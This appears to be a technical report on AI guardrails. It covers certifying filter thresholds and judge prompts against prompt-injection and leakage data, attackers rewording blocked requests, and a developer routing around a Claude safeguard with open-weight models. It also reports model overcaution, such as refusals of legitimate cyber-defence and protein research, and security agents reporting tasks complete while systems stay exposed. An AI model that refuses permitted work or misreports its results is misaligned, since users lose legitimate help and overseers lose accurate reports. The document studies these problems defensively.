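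If the filter returns a score, the team can test a series of thresholds, starting with a strict one and loosening it step by step until the result no longer supports the limit. The team then keeps the last threshold that passed. Because it stops at the first failure, it doesn't need a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds. Priye and colleagues use this kind of sequence.

### Choosing a prompt when the judge gives no score

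When an LLM judge returns only "block" or "allow", the team has to adjust the prompt instead of a threshold. Lowering a threshold can only flag more cases, while adding a sentence to the prompt may flag some new cases and clear others. Jawad and colleagues propose two methods for finding a prompt that stays within a limit on missed harmful cases and allows as many harmless ones as possible.

Both methods divide the labelled data into three parts. The researchers used 20% for writing prompts, 60% for checking them against the limit (the certification set) and 20% for a final test.

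The methods use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true miss rate that is plausible given the test result. If a prompt misses k of m forbidden cases, the bound is the miss rate at which the chance of k or fewer misses is small, such as 5%. With no misses in 59 cases, the bound is just under 5%, as in the calculation above. The methods certify a prompt only if its bound is at or below α, so an observed miss rate below α isn't enough.

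The simpler method, CPS (certified prompt search), has four steps:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run a program that tests and rewrites prompts on each, which produces 20 candidate prompts.
2. Run every candidate on the forbidden cases in the certification set and calculate its upper bound, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts.
3. Keep the candidates whose bound is at or below α.
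4. From these, choose the prompt that passes the most harmless cases in the certification set. If no candidate qualifies, return nothing.

CRISP, the second method, writes new prompts as it goes, whereas CPS can only choose among the prompts it starts with. Each round, CRISP has a language model rewrite the certified prompt with the best pass rate on the training data so that it blocks fewer harmless cases. It also has the model write a stricter version of the uncertified prompt with the fewest misses. Each request includes a few training examples that the prompt got wrong and a few it got right.

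This creates a statistical problem. If CRISP saw detailed certification results after every rewrite, it could end up with a prompt that suits those particular cases and does worse on new ones. CRISP therefore limits what the search can learn from the certification set:

- It first calculates the upper bound on the training data. If that is above α, it rejects the prompt without looking at the certification set.
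- Otherwise it calculates the bound on the certification set too. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, it reports the training bound, so the search learns only that the prompt passed this check.
- If the training bound is too optimistic, it reports a rounded certification result with an added margin. Each such report uses up part of a fixed allowance, and the search stops when the allowance runs out.

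Jawad and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets.

| Dataset | What the judge looks for | Forbidden / harmless cases in the certification set |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in outside documents | 903 / 897 |
| Deepset | Prompt injections and jailbreaks in user messages | 149 / 248 |
| System-prompt leakage | Replies that reveal a confidential system prompt | 140 / 138 |
| Sensitive information | Replies that reveal private data | 889 / 909 |

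The experiments on the two prompt-injection datasets used α values of 10%, 20% and 30% and allowed a 10% chance that the guarantee would be wrong. The next table shows the share of harmless test cases that passed. A dash means the method found no prompt it could certify.

| Dataset and judge | Method | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, gpt-4o-mini | CPS | 84% | 86% | 88% |
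| BIPIA, gpt-4o-mini | CRISP | 58% | 86% | 86% |
| BIPIA, gpt-5.4-mini | CPS | – | – | 86% |
| BIPIA, gpt-5.4-mini | CRISP | 78% | 85% | 89% |
| Deepset, gpt-4o-mini | CPS | – | 97% | 96% |
| Deepset, gpt-4o-mini | CRISP | 83% | 95% | 96% |
| Deepset, gpt-5.4-mini | CPS | – | 99% | 100% |
| Deepset, gpt-5.4-mini | CRISP | 94% | 99% | 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. The researchers also ran CRISP on 50 new random splits of BIPIA. All 49 prompts it certified at 20% met that limit, as did all 50 at 30%. Because the guarantee allows failures in up to 10% of cases, this suggests the method is more cautious than it needs to be.

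That caution blocks a lot of harmless text. At α = 10%, CRISP's prompts missed only 1% to 4% of attacks, but one of them passed only 58% of harmless BIPIA cases. For the same judge and limit, CPS found a much better prompt, which missed 6% of attacks and passed 84% of harmless cases. CRISP's main advantage is that it found a certifiable prompt in all 12 settings, while CPS failed in four.

The size of the certification set helps explain those failures. Deepset has 149 forbidden certification cases, so CPS could certify a prompt at α = 10% only if the prompt missed at most 5 of them, or 3.4%. On BIPIA, which has 903 cases, the prompt could miss up to about 7.4%. A team with few labelled attacks therefore needs a much better prompt to get the same guarantee.

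For the two output checks, the researchers tried only α = 30%. On sensitive information, CPS and CRISP both passed at least 96% of harmless replies. On system-prompt leakage, CPS passed 78% and CRISP 60%. An ordinary prompt optimiser that offers no guarantee missed fewer leaks than CRISP and passed 65% of harmless replies.

These limits are far looser than the bank's target for Rule 3 of one miss in 200. The pass rates would also be hard to accept in a busy product. At 85%, the service with a million messages a day would block about 150,000 permitted ones. Real traffic may be easier to judge than these datasets, but a team should test this in a trial before letting such a judge block anyone. The method is still useful because it makes the team state its limit and keeps the team from choosing a prompt that did well only by chance.

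### When the guarantee stops applying

The guarantee applies only if future messages come from the same mix as the certification set. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how badly a threshold can perform when they don't. The researchers tested an AI-agent guardrail that measures how similar texts are, and chose a threshold that produced no false alerts on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. By the same arithmetic as before, this would suggest a false positive rate of at most about 1.6%.

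On new legitimate tasks, the guardrail wrongly flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. With the stricter threshold, it also caught only 1 of the first model's 19 real problems, down from 11. The new tasks differed from the old ones in their wording and the format of their sources, so the study doesn't show which change was responsible. A bank that adds mortgages to its assistant would make a similar change, so it should test the guardrail on mortgage questions before relying on the old error rates.

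Updating the main model can cause the same problem for filters that read its internal signals. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a filter as damaged if, after an update, its false positive rate at the old threshold at least doubles or falls by at least half.

A filter's miss rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can reword a blocked message and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 40 attempts would get through at least once 87% of the time.

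Jawad and colleagues tested this by giving attackers up to 100 variants of each of 30 BIPIA attacks. Two prompts from ordinary optimisers let at least one variant through for 80% of the attacks, and one of those prompts reached that rate within 40 tries. CRISP's strictest prompt stayed at or below 7%. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because 7% of 30 is only two attacks and a true rate of nearly 20% could produce the same result. The researchers also prepared the variants in advance and used the same ones against every prompt, whereas a determined attacker would study the responses and adapt. They say their guarantee doesn't cover such attackers.

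Limiting repeated attempts would help here, because when a customer rephrases the same blocked request 30 times, the bank learns something it couldn't learn from any single message.

### Users hidden by the average

A low overall refusal rate can also hide a group of users whom the filter blocks far more often. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the earlier version of Anthropic's filters refused only 0.38% of production traffic. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced that version, reports that it wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and 1.50% of those in MMLU, a more general exam. If one request in 1,000 resembled a GPQA chemistry question, those errors would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, so a team watching only the average would probably not notice them. In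 the paper's tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of protection.

The affected group can also be a religious or ethnic one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that naming such a group can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt, and that overall scores don't reveal these differences. It examined refusals by main models, but external filters may have the same fault because guardrail training data can contain biases, as *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Jawad and colleagues did not test for unequal treatment and acknowledge that their average pass rate may hide it.

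The remedy is to measure each group separately, which takes more data. By Priye and colleagues' figures, guarantees for 50 groups would need 22,500 cases in total, compared with 179 for a single overall guarantee. The bank could start with a few groups it is worried about, such as customers writing in Welsh or reporting a theft. Checking for false positives is fairly easy because permitted messages are easy to collect. If the filter flagged none of 299 permitted messages in Welsh, the bank could be 95% confident that the filter wrongly blocks at most 1% of such messages.

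## False refusals and what to do after a request is flagged

At a threshold of 0.5, the bank's filter wrongly flags 30 of 980 permitted messages. The product can then refuse the request, which would be a false refusal, or it can ask the customer a question, run a slower check or bring in a member of staff. To choose well, the team needs to know which harmless requests its filter and its main model reject.

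### Refusal rates from 2023 to 2026

When someone asked the original version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it couldn't help people obtain illegal drugs. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions like this one, worded like unsafe ones. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its standard system prompt, it fully refused only 14%, and Meta stopped recommending the prompt.

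A year later, leading models could answer nearly all of these questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore automated the writing of test prompts. One language model wrote harmful requests and turned them into harmless ones that looked suspicious, and three others voted on whether the results were safe, which produced 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The benchmark's hard subset contains only prompts that at least three large models had refused, so a score on it doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Researchers still use both tests, for example in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026).

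Developers report very low false-refusal rates for newer models in their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, gives a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, with most of the refusals on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic says that in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. It says that Opus 5 has among the lowest refusal rates of any recent model on harmless requests in general.

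False refusal rates in independent tests depend heavily on the subject. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages and counted only refusals that gave the user nothing useful. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, but the older GPT-4o refused 2% of those in Zulu.

Results in protein design are very different. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests, in sets of three that differed only in the target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from tuberculosis bacteria, or a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates as dangerous. Each model received every request five times. The researchers, all from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, also wrote 15 openly harmful requests as a control. The table shows how often some of the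 models refused.

| Model | Human proteins | Borderline germs | Toxins and the most dangerous germs | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
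| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Requests about human proteins are ordinary research, and 13 of the 19 models refused 6% of them or fewer. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of these requests as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 already refused all the openly harmful requests, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on it there.

To compare models, Weidener and colleagues subtract the refusal rate for human proteins from the rate for toxins and the most dangerous germs. Grok scores highest, at 0.787 out of 1. But this measure counts every refusal in the toxin group as correct, even though those requests also have a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, could be the start of a treatment. Gemini scores only 0.13, below Opus 4.7's 0.23, despite refusing almost all of the openly harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones. A team should decide which requests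 should be refused before it relies on anyone's ranking.

Anthropic's refusals seem to come largely from a filter rather than from the model itself. Nearly all of them came with the same stated reason. Changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. If a filter is responsible, an engineer building on the service can't fix these refusals by rewriting the prompt.

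### Scale's study of student defenders

Weidener and colleagues generated their requests from templates. The most detailed evidence on requests from real users comes from cybersecurity. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests served legitimate defence, but the models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%.

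| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
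| User states authorisation | 21.8% |
| User doesn't state authorisation | 11.6% |

All three models date from 2024, so current ones may refuse at different rates. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary on Scale's website, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but in the paper the figure also includes deflections and answers too general to act on.

The method of counting refusals is a bigger problem. A program searched each response for certain phrases and counted any match as a refusal. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. Counting such answers as refusals would inflate the refusal rate for malware analysis more than for log analysis.

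Three of the researchers also labelled 200 responses by hand. They agreed with the program on 80% of them, and counted 35% as refusals where the program counted 50%. These percentages imply that the program wrongly counted about 35 of its 100 refusals and missed about 5 among the other 100 responses. Responses that the program did not count as refusals are far more common in the full data, so if the same error rates applied there, the two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel out. The program's refusal rates are therefore not necessarily upper bounds, although the paper concludes that they are.

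The models refused requests with attack vocabulary 2.72 times as often as the rest. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the researchers sorted requests by keyword and did not match them in pairs, so the requests with attack words may also have asked for riskier things. The published rates imply that these requests made up only about 5% of the total, so nearly nine in ten refusals involved none of the listed words.

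Students who said they were on the blue team (the defenders) or in a sanctioned competition were refused more often than those who didn't. When the researchers had a language model remove these statements and tried the requests again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a statement of permission may mark the request as sensitive, or may resemble the false claims people make in jailbreak attempts. The refusal rate was 50.0% for requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, but by the same arithmetic this group had only about ten requests.

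Campbell also reports that the models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. This advantage disappeared when the request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

A student who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but an automated agent may not be able to do either. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent could fail silently, reporting its task as complete while leaving the system exposed.

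### Why harmless requests fail

Röttger and colleagues blame false refusals on models that are too sensitive to particular words. Scale's paper suggests a broader cause, based on tests of how well different features predicted which requests the models had refused. Given one refused request and one answered request, a predictor based on attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation would pick the refused one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor based on embeddings, which capture a request's meaning, would pick it about 83% of the time. Asking how a piece of malware survives a restart, for example, is close in meaning to asking for malware that can do so, so removing a few words from a blocklist wouldn't solve the problem.

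The filter also lacks context about the user, much like the model that kept flagging a company's nightly backups. Earlier conversations could supply some of that context. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes work on safeguards that use context from several conversations. OpenAI presents this as protection against abuse, but the same information could show that a user has been maintaining one piece of software for months.

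Training can also reward refusal too crudely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI used to train models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The researchers gave o3, which was trained this way, two versions of a question about igniting a material used in fireworks. It fully answered the version in neutral technical language and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although both asked for the same information. A model like this will turn away honest people who phrase a question badly, while dishonest people can get an answer by wording it neutrally.

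### Answering the safe part of a request

The most direct way to fix a filter that blocks harmless requests is to add harmless examples that resemble harmful ones to its training data, as IBM's researchers did for their self-harm detector. Teams should also test whether their own system prompts cause false refusals. In the XSTest study, adding a safety prompt to a small model from the French company Mistral reduced unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%.

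OpenAI's remedy for the main model is called safe completion, and it introduced the method with GPT-5 in August 2025. The aim is to give as much help as the policy permits. Yuan and colleagues train the model in two stages. It first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward *r* is their product:

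r = h × s

For example, with invented numbers, a complete but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the general answer. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

OpenAI had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing to match. The old policy required the model to refuse a request that looked too much like one for advice on breaking the law. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier. The model may therefore outline the methods car thieves commonly use but may not give a working procedure.

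To measure the effect of safe-completion training, OpenAI built two models that differed only in that training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, but the gain was small on harmless and dual-use prompts.

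Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Among unsafe replies to 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safe-completion training.

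These results are good, but they do little for users who were wrongly refused. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where a refusal with some legal alternatives replaced a one-line refusal. Partial answers can also be of little use to an expert. When GPT-5 received the fireworks question, it withheld the figures and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, which a licensed technician would probably already have. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, still refused 57.9% of the requests about human proteins, though an external filter may have caused some of those refusals.

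*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It doesn't change the boundary between refusing and answering, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusals. This would make false refusals less frustrating, but wouldn't prevent them.

The bank could use a safe completion for the customer who asks whether to buy gold. The assistant would explain what affects the price of gold and how gold funds work, decline to say whether she should buy, and offer an appointment with an adviser. To allow this, the filter has to pass its flag to the main model as an instruction instead of ending the conversation.

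### Choosing what a flag should do

When a partial answer isn't possible, the product has several other options. The best choice depends on why the filter's result is uncertain and how serious a mistake would be.

| Action | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Requests that nobody should get help with | Every false positive becomes a false refusal |
| Ask for clarification | Requests that one more fact would settle | The user can lie, and an automated agent may have nobody to ask |
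| Delay for another check | Borderline requests, if a slower check is more accurate | The user has to wait |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Tasks that are dangerous only in the hands of a very capable model | Harmless requests get worse answers |
| Send to human review | Rare requests with serious or permanent consequences | Review takes staff time and exposes private messages |
| Flag the account | Repeated requests that look harmless one at a time | A mistake can affect the user's unrelated work |

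For the bank's investment rule, falling back to a weaker model would not help, because it can recommend gold as easily as a strong one. A clarifying question could work well in other cases. If a customer asks to move all her savings tonight, the assistant can ask whether someone told her to. A scammer may have coached her to say no, so the bank would still want a delay or a phone call for large sums. In cybersecurity, asking whether the user has permission is much less useful, because an attacker can simply lie.

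OpenAI has used several of these actions. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding tool Codex, with added classifiers that looked for suspicious cyber activity. It rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. Rerouting at least lets a programmer or an agent continue working, but OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, could trigger it.

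At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program told users when they had been switched to a weaker model, though OpenAI promised to add notices to the other versions of Codex within days. Developers could see which model had replied in the request logs, but those who didn't check might waste hours trying to work out why the answers had become worse. Users could report a mistake with a feedback command, or get the stronger model back by joining a verification programme. OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests, so that users would have less need to enrol.

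With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a visible delay, with a message that the request needs additional safety checks. If the reply passes, it continues; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". During the wait, OpenAI may offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that doesn't use these extra checks. OpenAI says this control won't switch models silently.

This is clearly better for users than the earlier rerouting, because a harmless request can still get the strong model's answer and the user decides whether to wait for it. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page how long the checks usually take or how many flagged requests pass them, so it is hard to judge how much waiting this involves.

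If a user sends many cyber or biology requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional checks on all of the account's requests to the larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever their subject. New risky activity extends the period. This makes it harder to spread an attack over many small requests, but it may also slow a security researcher's ordinary requests, such as drafting an email.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI can also suspend an organisation's access to a model with strong cyber skills after enough suspicious activity. If the organisation sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. If the bank used such a model without sending identifiers, a few customers who kept pasting malware into the chat could cause the assistant to stop working for everyone.

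### Reporting a mistake

A suspension from OpenAI's API lasts up to seven days, and a company that needs access sooner has to contact support. In Codex or ChatGPT, a thumbs-down on a wrongly blocked reply gives OpenAI feedback but doesn't immediately lift an account-level check. OpenAI asks users whose harmless work is repeatedly blocked to contact support with the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short description without sensitive details.

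OpenAI also suggests asking again with a narrower scope and a focus on the defensive outcome, but warns that different wording doesn't change what is allowed. This advice is reasonable, but attackers also rephrase their requests, so a later check may flag an honest user's second attempt as a possible attack.

The bank could use a simpler process, in which each refusal includes a reference number and a button to contact a staff member who can see the flagged message and complete the request. The reviewer should record whether the filter or the main model caused the refusal. Confirmed mistakes can then go into the training and test data. Complaints will always undercount false refusals because many customers leave without complaining.

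### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Because an appeal comes only after work has been interrupted, security professionals who would trigger the same filter every day need permission in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes that grant it. OpenAI launched its programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on the same day it announced the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that the text of a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can't show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so it looks at the person's identity and purpose.

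The programme now belongs to Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits its use to systems and data that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, which is free and covers the Opus and Sonnet models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
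|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Organisations, and independent researchers, software maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards |
| What they must provide | Proof of identity and details of the intended use, plus extra account security for individuals | Identity verification, a description of the security work, and a declaration about their security controls |
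| First tier | Daybreak Blue, for defensive work | Defense |
| More permissive tier | Daybreak Red, with separate approval | Red Team, not open to individuals |
| What stays blocked | Stealing data, creating or deploying malware, destructive or unauthorised tests | Control systems for hacked machines, mass data theft, ransomware |

The tiers loosen restrictions on different kinds of security work. SiliconANGLE reports that Daybreak Blue lets teams scan their code for flaws, check their patches and analyse malware. At launch, Blue didn't cover testing whether a newly found flaw was exploitable, so teams needed Daybreak Red and its specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for that. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with Blue.

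OpenAI doesn't approve users automatically, and the requirements can change after a user has joined. Liu's *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model* reproduces an email that told members to set up a physical security key by 1 September 2026 to use the Blue model. The requirement is inconvenient, but a stolen account with looser guardrails would be valuable to an attacker.

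The approval is also narrow. An Anthropic approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the looser safeguards to the uses the applicant described and to a single Anthropic organisation account. Anthropic monitors use and can narrow or withdraw the approval. OpenAI ties Blue approval to particular people or services, projects and models, and doesn't let a company extend its access to customers.

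Monitoring depends on stored data. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI handles retention separately, and its approval neither grants nor replaces an agreement not to retain data. Anthropic's requirement makes sense, because a verified tester could still attack a system without permission, and Anthropic would have trouble noticing without a record. But defenders often have the most sensitive material to protect.

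OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the identity and use-case requirements won't prevent all misuse. Criminals can borrow identities or invent a plausible job. Verification still makes repeated abuse harder, because someone who loses access needs another identity rather than just another email address.

### One developer's complaint

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026) is a software engineer's furious account of running into these safeguards. He says he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for easy security improvements to a product he was working on, and it found a flaw that needed a one-line fix. When he went ahead, he says, a safeguard stopped the work.

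He considered applying for verification but objected to nearly every part of it. He would have to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, and Anthropic might still say no. He also pointed out that criminals can use models with no safeguards. He instead used open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) hosted in the EU, including GLM 5.3, to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the repair.

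This is one angry account, and it doesn't include the exact requests, but the basic complaint is justified. Anthropic's policy treats writing secure code and installing patches as benign, so blocking a one-line repair looks like a mistake. A user shouldn't need a passport to recover from the filter's mistake, and a more accurate filter would be a better remedy.

Another of his complaints is harder to resolve. He wanted to know whether public attack code could work against his own services, and he says that Claude refused and directed him to an older model, which also resisted. An intruder would also adapt attack code to a particular target, and the text of a request can't prove that the user owns the target. In this case, the companies have a good reason to ask for evidence from outside the conversation.

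His success with GLM 5.3 weakens Anthropic's case for blocking him, though, because Anthropic's policy is more lenient about flaws that other widely available models can find. It doesn't justify removing the safeguard altogether, because Claude may be able to find flaws that GLM 5.3 can't.

Some of the burden of verification may be avoidable. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as for an appeal, but doesn't copy them. This means fewer places could leak them, though the applicant still has to trust Persona. If a developer only wants to test his own website, proof that he controls it might be more useful than a passport. He could place a file on the server, as website owners sometimes do to get a security certificate. An intruder who had taken over the server could pass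 the same test, so the AI company would still need some monitoring.

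## Running the checks within limits of time and cost

OpenAI's extra checks on GPT-5.6 make only some users wait, but every guardrail uses some time and computing power, even on messages it passes. A word list uses almost none, while a language model used as a guardrail has to read the text and perhaps reason about it, and the operator pays for each token it reads or writes. Where the check runs affects how much of the delay a customer notices.

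### Where the customer waits

Suppose the bank's main model produces its first word after 0.7 seconds and its last after 10, and each check takes 0.3 seconds. These numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Wait for the first word | What the customer sees after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Input check, then the model | 1.0 seconds | A refusal |
| Input check alongside the model | 0.7 seconds | A refusal, or a few words and then a refusal if the check is slow |
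| Check on the text as it streams | Just over 0.7 seconds | Part of an answer that suddenly stops |
| Check on the finished answer | 10.3 seconds | A refusal after a long wait |

OpenAI recommends running an input check before the agent starts when starting it would be expensive or risky, and running both at the same time when a fast reply matters more than some wasted work. At the bank, an agent that starts early could freeze a card before the check finishes. To prevent this, the bank could let the model start drafting immediately but hold every tool call until the check has passed.

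Independent checks can also run at the same time, so that the customer waits for the slowest one rather than for each in turn.

A check that runs on the finished answer has the most information, but it would leave a customer in a chat looking at an empty screen for ten seconds. It suits emails and other text that nobody reads while the model is writing.

Checking the text as it streams avoids the wait, but the product may have to stop an answer midway. For organisations with an agreement not to retain data, OpenAI may return a policy error in the middle of a streamed reply. The developer's software has to handle this by removing the fragment or marking it as incomplete. Otherwise an explanation of how to dispute a payment might stop just before it gives the deadline, and the customer could take it for the whole answer.

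The software also has to stop the output promptly once a classifier flags it. When Anthropic tested its first constitutional classifiers, one attack seemed to defeat them completely. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the output classifier had flagged the text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) through. A team should test whether the flag was right and also what reaches the screen after it.

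### Judging an answer before it is finished

Many guardrail models are designed to check complete answers. A team can still use one on streaming text by sending it the answer so far at regular intervals, but the guardrail then rereads all the earlier text at each check. With a check every 32 tokens, a 960-token answer needs 30 checks. Unless the software caches earlier work, the guardrail reads 14,880 tokens in total, more than 15 times the length of the answer.

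Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's family of guardrail models, including a streaming version that avoids this repetition. This version processes each token once, as the main model produces it, and labels the answer so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers text that may be harmful depending on the setting or the policy, and developers can choose whether each product treats it as safe or unsafe.

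To train such a model, the team needed to know where each harmful answer turns harmful, but its labels covered only whole answers. It found the turning point automatically:

1. Cut the answer off after a given token and have several language models write continuations.
2. Have the full-text version of Qwen3Guard judge the completed answers. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate.
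3. Ask a large language model whether the text up to that token is already unsafe, ignoring what might follow.
4. Take the first token that passes both tests as the turning point.

The third step is necessary because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Without it, the guardrail might learn to stop answers that do not yet contain anything harmful.

The streaming version flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are classified as controversial or unsafe, so a single misclassified token can't end a reply. On average it scores about two points lower than the full-text version, which is a small drop given that it has to classify text before the sentence is finished.

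The team also tested how quickly the guardrail reacts. Human annotators marked the sentence where each of 813 answers first became unsafe or controversial, and the guardrail first flagged the answer within that sentence about 86% of the time. On 569 samples that included the main model's reasoning as well as its answer, it caught the problem within 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time. The team discarded samples on which annotators disagreed, so the guardrail would probably do worse on unclear ones.

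Instead of cutting an answer off, a product can keep a short buffer and rewrite what the guardrail flags. The Qwen researchers combined their streaming guardrail with CARE, an existing method that rolls the answer back after a flag and steers the model towards a safer continuation. They used a buffer of 40 tokens and allowed up to five retries. With a small Qwen model that answered without reasoning first, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Customers occasionally have to wait while the model tries again, but most would probably prefer that to half an answer.

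### A cheap check on everything

A bank can use an accurate but slow LLM judge as the second step of a cascade. A cheaper, faster check examines every message and passes only those it flags to the judge, which makes the final decision.

Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per message, the expensive one costs 50, and the cheap check passes on 5% of messages. The average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units

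instead of 50. The saving shrinks as the cheap check flags more. If it passes on 20%, the average is 11 units, and at 98% the cascade costs as much as running the expensive check on everything.

Delay works the same way, but the average is less informative. If the cheap check takes 0.05 seconds and the expensive one takes one second, the average delay is 0.1 seconds, but one customer in 20 waits more than a second. Most of those customers sent harmless messages, because forbidden messages are rare.

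The cascade blocks a forbidden request only if both checks flag it, so a miss by either check lets the request through. Suppose the cheap check catches 95 of 100 forbidden requests and the expensive check catches 90% of those 95. The cascade then blocks 85.5 on average, because the cheap check misses 5 and the expensive one misses another 9.5.

False positives become rarer for the same reason. If the cheap check wrongly sends 5% of permitted messages to the expensive check, and the expensive check wrongly flags 2% of those, the two together wrongly flag only 0.1% of permitted messages. The team can therefore set a low threshold for the cheap check, because its false positives lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

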